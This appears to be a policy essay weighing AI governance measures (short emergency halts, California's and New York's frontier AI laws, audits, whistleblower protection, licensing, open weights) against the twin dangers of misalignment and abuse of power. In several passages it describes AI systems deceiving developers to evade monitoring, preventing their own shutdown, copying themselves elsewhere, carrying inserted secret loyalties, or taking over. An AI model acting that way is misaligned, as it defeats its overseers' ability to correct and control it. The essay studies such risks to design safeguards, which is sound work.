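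A more general answer is to let one official order a short halt and require others to approve anything longer. Under a similar rule in American surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order but has to apply for one within seven days. For AI, a single official could stop a system for 72 hours, after which it would restart unless the government persuaded a judge to extend the halt. Under the British amendment, by contrast, the company would have to go to court to get the system back on.

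This design has weaknesses too. An official could issue one short order after another, so the law would have to forbid repeated orders on the same evidence. Three days might be long enough to do lasting damage, for instance if a president switched off the systems that a rival institution needed during a coup. A restart after 72 hours could also be disastrous if the judge had not had time to understand the danger.

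The law would also have to specify what happens if a keyholder does not answer, which Ansari identifies as an open question. An AI that disrupts communications could prevent its own shutdown if silence counts as refusal, but if it counts as approval, an official could send the request at night and act before anyone woke up. Counting silence as approval is safer for a short halt, which ends automatically, than for an extension that could last for months. Deputies on duty at all hours would reduce the problem in both cases.

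## Which measures stay acceptable whichever danger proves real

A measure is acceptable under both dangers if it reduces the harm from misalignment or abuse of power and adds little or nothing to the harm from the other. It is safer still if a legislature can easily reverse it. Many control measures only require companies to disclose information or let outsiders check their systems, which gives officials less power to abuse. A shutdown power lets officials stop other people's work, so it needs approval from several people or a right of appeal.

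### Public safety plans

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. According to the official digest on CalMatters, large developers must also explain how they use national and international standards, and must send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

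New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 to decide which models and companies it covers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

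These laws help against misalignment by letting outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the risks they cover include a model evading its developer's control. But the laws leave most precautions to the companies. The New York legislature accepts that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, according to the text on the State Senate website. Critics also think California gave away too much. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. The law also caps penalties at $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), which a leading AI company could easily afford.

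Publication carries little risk of abuse because everyone gets the same information. It may even restrain officials. Published test results would at least have let outsiders compare them with the government's claim about Anthropic's model. The laws do less to expose abuse directly. California defines catastrophic risk by the number of people injured or the financial damage, so a ruler's use of AI to entrench himself without hurting anyone might not meet the definition.

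A legislature could repeal these duties with few lasting effects, and the federal government might end them first. It has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act despite a White House order that threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

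It is too early to tell whether SB 53 has made any model safer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, while government bodies check the claims. A year after the law passed, the paper argued that California still needed better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

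### Incident reports and whistleblowers

According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours. New York's limit is 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter limits matter if a dangerous system is spreading, though even 24 hours may be too slow for an emergency shutdown.

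New York's definition of an incident covers some early signs of misalignment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit. The AI Kill Switch Act has a broader exclusion for incidents in structured testing. IRMI adds that the public will be able to report incidents in New York, and reports must state whether a company was using the model internally.

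Deciding who should receive sensitive reports is harder. Winter and Bullock prefer a federal agency because most states can't store or analyse such material securely. They describe an earlier federal proposal that would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. A federal agency may be the most competent recipient, but the president can control what it does with the reports. Forethought would also give sensitive information to legislators from all the major parties and to independent experts. That makes leaks more likely, but it stops one official from suppressing a report or being the only person to benefit from it.

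Employees may know about a danger that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed the protection. An engineer outside the safety team who discovered a hidden loyalty might therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. That may not be enough, because a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

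The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill this gap by protecting people who report "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security to the government. Winter and Bullock were still urging Congress to pass it in April 2026. They expect the main drawback to be some frivolous lawsuits. The bill would help against both misalignment and abuse of power, but someone who suspects the government of abuse also needs a safe way to reach a legislator or a court.

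Whistleblowing depends on human staff, and AI may replace many of them. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. This could catch a ruler who had dismissed everyone who might object. But it would also give a misaligned system a permitted way to contact outsiders, which it could use to make false accusations, so it is less clearly acceptable than protecting human whistleblowers.

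### Outside auditors and evaluators

California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required annual independent audits, but SB 53 dropped the requirement. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that all auditors who check compliance with the state's AI laws must register by 2029, and that some can apply for a higher, government-approved status. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months. A company that chooses an audit may reduce its legal liability.

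An audit can uncover a false safety claim that published plans alone would not reveal. But audits also give whoever approves the auditors some influence over companies. A hostile government could approve only auditors who shared its views, then use their reports as grounds for action. An auditor who depends on the company for future business may also be too lenient. These problems seem manageable if companies can choose among several approved auditors, auditors publish their main findings, and a court rather than the auditor decides on any penalty.

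Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can watch training as it happens. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Continuous access might have let METR and Redwood Research check OpenAI's fixes after their pilot review.

A voluntary pledge may be too easy to undo, since a company could withdraw access just when the results became embarrassing. A legal duty would be firmer but riskier. On 18 September California's governor signed an order that contemplates placing government-approved verifiers inside AI companies and developing a government-verified kill switch. That would put the evaluators close to the power to order a shutdown, and officials might use them to build a case against a company they disliked. Keeping the evaluators separate from the people who can order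 a shutdown would reduce that risk.

### Hidden loyalties and the security of model weights

Because questioning a model is far from enough to find a secret loyalty, Forethought wants auditors to have access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code, its change history, and logs. A saboteur may have used an unusual technique that is much easier to spot in the code than in the finished model. Auditors should also try to insert a loyalty under realistic conditions, to see whether the company's defences catch the attempt.

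These audits can also catch misaligned goals, though they may miss a sophisticated loyalty. They are only one part of Forethought's plan, which sets rules for how people may use AI and then makes those rules hard to evade:

- Developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty.
- Armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, so that one compromised supplier cannot deliver a coup.
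- No single person commands enough military AI to seize power.
- Autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI choosing to obey.

Most of these rules would help under both dangers. The second and fourth would also limit the damage from a misaligned military system. The first is harder to carry out than it looks, because laws are ambiguous and someone has to interpret them. If the AI deferred completely to a committee, or followed the private intentions of the people who wrote its instructions, that group could stage a coup. Forethought's main advice is to test models beforehand on a huge number of difficult cases, but the testers may not think of the case that matters.

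Security for model weights protects against thieves and against tampering by the company's own staff. Forethought considers senior executives the greatest threat, because they can demand access that others would never get. It proposes splitting development among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and taking a digital fingerprint of each model after training. Checking a model against its fingerprint shows whether the weights have changed since then, but not whether someone inserted a loyalty earlier, so audits are still necessary.

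Strong security also makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere. But executives or officials could use security as an excuse to keep the best systems for themselves. A company can relax its security at any time, so strong security is acceptable now, provided it restricts the chief executive and the president's staff as well as outsiders.

### Advanced AI for courts, legislatures and the press

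Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worries that officials and companies with advanced AI will outmanoeuvre everyone who is supposed to check them. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she recommended making sure that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists also have excellent AI systems. These could help a legislative committee search thousands of pages of agency records, or help a judge test the government's technical case for extending a shutdown.

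This is part of Hadshar's wider ranking of measures against concentrated power. She ranks highest the measures that help people understand what is happening, such as public AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, because they are useful against many routes to power. She also favours transparency, wider access to computing power and AI that follows the law. She ranks audits for hidden loyalties lower because they address only some kinds of power grab. Qureshi notes in a summary of the interview that Hadshar is deliberately uncertain about these priorities. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says nobody yet knows how the main threats compare in importance.

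Wider access could increase the danger from misalignment, because the shared systems might be dangerous and a model with a hidden goal could influence the courts, the legislature and the press at the same time. Forethought would therefore share different capabilities with different people. It would make most strategic and analytical tools public, give hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems, and keep military tools under the supervision of several government bodies. Each institution could also use models from more than one developer.

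There is no evidence yet on whether such access would restrain a government. The access is also too easy to undo, because an executive that supplied a court's AI could withdraw it after an unfavorable ruling. Courts and legislatures would be safer with their own AI budgets and contracts.

### Licensing and a single national project

Licensing is more contentious because officials can refuse a licence. Winter and Bullock describe a strict version, modelled on American drug regulation, in which companies could develop only systems already proven safe. They oppose it partly because authoritarian countries would continue the research anyway.

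If misalignment is the danger, a licensing requirement lets officials stop a reckless company before it trains a model, which incident reports can't do, but only if officials recognise the danger that early. Licensing is also easy to misuse, which matters if abuse of power is the danger. An official can ruin a company by asking for one more test, and outsiders may be unable to tell this from honest caution.

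Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would limit that abuse. But if a company is allowed to proceed when officials miss the deadline, as in the proposed federal testing framework, a dangerous model could go ahead untested. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, though licensed companies may lobby to keep it as a barrier to new competitors.

Even Forethought, which worries mainly about coups, accepts that governments might require approval for certain dangerous developments. It sees more promise in contracts that let both the company and the government veto dangerous projects. Such contracts divide power more evenly than an approval requirement does, but the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government may punish a company for insisting on its own terms.

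A single national project is less clearly acceptable under both dangers. It would remove competitors and undermine several of the measures above. Its staff would know far more than anyone else about how to insert and detect secret loyalties, so outside auditors would struggle to check its work. If the project used its own AI to audit itself, the auditing system might have the same secret loyalty as the systems it was checking. If there are several developers of similar ability, each can use its own systems to monitor the others'.

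Forethought recommends avoiding such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and sets out precautions in case a government goes ahead:

- The government works in partnership with private companies rather than nationalising them.
- Several organisations sell access to the project's models.
- Courts, legislative committees and preferably allied countries supervise it.
- No senior official can make major decisions alone.

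Hadshar and her colleague Will MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that managed the global satellite network. An international body would govern AI development but contract the work to several competing companies. This might keep more of the checks that a single project removes. Hadshar acknowledges that the model depends on AI not improving so suddenly that one company leaves the rest behind. She also doubts that anyone can design a powerful new institution that will stay under control.

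A badly run project would be hard to undo, because it would hold the expertise, computing power and perhaps military systems that its opponents would need. No government has run a project of this kind, so the evidence consists of analogies and arguments.

### Whether to restrict open weights

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models may move the risk to places where nobody can see it. Users who lose legal access can turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips. Gomes cites a network that, according to American prosecutors, smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools.

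The case for open models as a protection against concentrated power is strong outside the richest countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and 30 of those countries offer the chips that advanced AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Most governments can't train a leading model, so without open models they depend on a foreign company that could raise its prices or a foreign government that could cut them off.

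Gomes accepts that people can easily remove an open model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough. But he points out that closed models can have the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to weaken the safeguards of one of its closed models with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A ban on releasing weights would not have prevented this.

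The experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally hard to control. OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers submit, close an account, or shut the service down, but nobody can do any of this to a model running on a stranger's computer. The smuggling case is also limited evidence, because it shows that some buyers evade controls but not how many others the controls stopped. Employees' use of a forbidden chatbot is weak evidence about who could run a catastrophically dangerous model.

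The best argument for restriction is that it keeps options open, since a government can release a model later but can never recall one it has released. This argument applies to the most capable new models, not to older, weaker ones already in circulation. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the restricted period will let a company or government gain a lasting lead.

Gomes describes two alternatives to a simple ban. One combines restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which would keep more users visible to auditors. The other, which he prefers, lets weights circulate but builds checks into the chips that run them. Both give someone new surveillance powers, and the second can't cover the many existing chips without these checks. A staged release, like the one Forethought suggests for hacking tools, would be simpler. A government could publish a date after which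 it must justify further delay.

### How the measures compare

The verdicts in the table are judgements, and the evidence behind most of them is thin.

| Measure | If misalignment is the danger | If abuse is the danger | How easily undone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plans | Expose weak precautions | Give officials little private advantage | Easily | Passes |
| Incident reports | Give earlier warning | Safer with several recipients | Easily | Passes |
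| Whistleblower protection | Reveals dangers a company hides | Also reveals plots, if a channel avoids the abuser | Easily | Passes |
| Outside audits and embedded evaluators | Test companies' claims | Could help officials target a company | Fairly easily | Passes with safeguards |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | May also find unintended goals | Help against coups, but may weaken some checks | Fairly easily | Passes with safeguards |
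| Security of model weights | Hinders theft and escape | Helps if it also restrains leaders | Easily, but a leak is permanent | Passes with safeguards |
| AI for courts, legislatures and the press | Spreads flawed systems if all use one model | Strengthens checks on the executive | Too easily | Passes with safeguards |
| Licensing | Can stop a dangerous model early | Lets officials block rivals | Legally easy, politically harder | Depends on the danger |
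| Single national project | May end a domestic race | Removes competing centres of power | With great difficulty | Depends on the danger |
| Restricting open weights | Prevents irreversible release | Increases dependence on a few suppliers | Easily, though a lead may last | Depends on the danger |
| Promoting open weights | Makes recall impossible | Spreads capability | Impossible for released models | Depends on the danger |

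### When information serves a bad government

Even the measures that pass can help an abusive government. Officials can learn from incident reports where a company is vulnerable, and from audits how its most valuable systems work. A government that wanted to seize a company's models or ruin its reputation could use both. Verification can also lead to control. California went from transparency to auditors and a possible kill switch within about a year, and on 18 November 2026 it recommended further legislation on safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency responses (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

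That history doesn't show that transparency caused the later proposals, since serious AI incidents happened in between. It does mean that a legislature should judge each new power separately, not as a small addition to an accepted one. A legislature can also make the government disclose its own conduct, because requiring disclosure only from companies gives the government an advantage over them. Forethought wants outsiders to know who is using powerful AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and it would apply this to the military as well as to companies.

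A leader who planned to seize power might remove the protections first. Forethought admits this is a real risk but still expects protections to help. It argues that one person can't remove all of them alone, that removing one that is popular and imposes little burden would attract attention, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never form the plan. This is a reasonable argument for adopting protections early, while leaders don't yet know who will benefit from removing them. The argument is weaker where one person already controls the supposedly independent overseers.

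### Moving the danger from one actor to another

Hadshar warns that some protections may only change who is likely to seize power. An audit for secret loyalties makes a coup by a company harder. But a well-meaning company might have inserted a secret loyalty so that it could disable its systems if a government misused them, and the audit would remove that defence. Similarly, government oversight of AI companies protects against abuse by their executives but gives officials more opportunity to abuse their own position.

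An invented example shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose a company and a government each have a 4% chance of seizing power, and audits halve the company's chance to 2%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the audits reduce expected harm as long as they raise the government's chance by less than 2 percentage points. If a government takeover would be twice as bad, the limit is 1 point. If the audits also reduce the chance of an AI takeover by 1 point, and that would be as bad as a company takeover, the limits rise to 3 points and 1.5 points.

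Hadshar's example is a better reason to pair audits with open protections than to give up audits. A company can publish rules under which its models refuse to help with a coup, and write the same limits into its government contracts. These measures provide much of the protection that a benevolent secret loyalty would, and other people can check them. A secret loyalty is only as trustworthy as the few people who know about it. It would also make the model harder to audit for misalignment, because auditors would have to decide which hidden behaviour was intended.

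The same approach works for oversight. A law that lets officials inspect a company's systems can also let legislators and independent experts inspect the government's. There is still no general answer to whether companies or governments deserve more trust. Hadshar observes that people disagree sharply about whether they would rather have Google or the US government as world dictator.

### Whether the acceptable measures are strong enough

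The measures that are acceptable under both dangers mostly produce information, which doesn't stop a misaligned AI. In the invented example, suppose a government adopts all of these measures and otherwise decentralizes, and that the measures help only if misalignment is the real danger. For decentralizing to match the best alternative, they would have to reduce the loss in that case from 100 to about 91 at p = 0.7, and to about 76 at p = 0.9. Someone who expects severe misalignment could reasonably doubt that reports and audits would remove a quarter of the harm, especially since they would also make a centralized project safer.

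One reply is that these measures make it easier to decide when something stronger is necessary. In the earlier example of a government waiting for a test, waiting was more valuable when the test was more sensitive. Incident reports and embedded evaluators could improve sensitivity in this way. Singer and colleagues make a similar case for SB 53.

This reply works only if the warning arrives in time and somebody has the authority to act on it. A government could prepare by combining the acceptable measures with a narrow emergency power, such as the 72-hour halt described earlier. The power would be harder to pass than a transparency law, but it would be a much smaller concession for people who fear abuse than a licensing system or a national project. Those who think a dangerous model could escape without warning will still find it inadequate. They have to argue for the stronger measures from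 their own estimate of the danger, because no list of widely acceptable policies will provide the protection they think is necessary.
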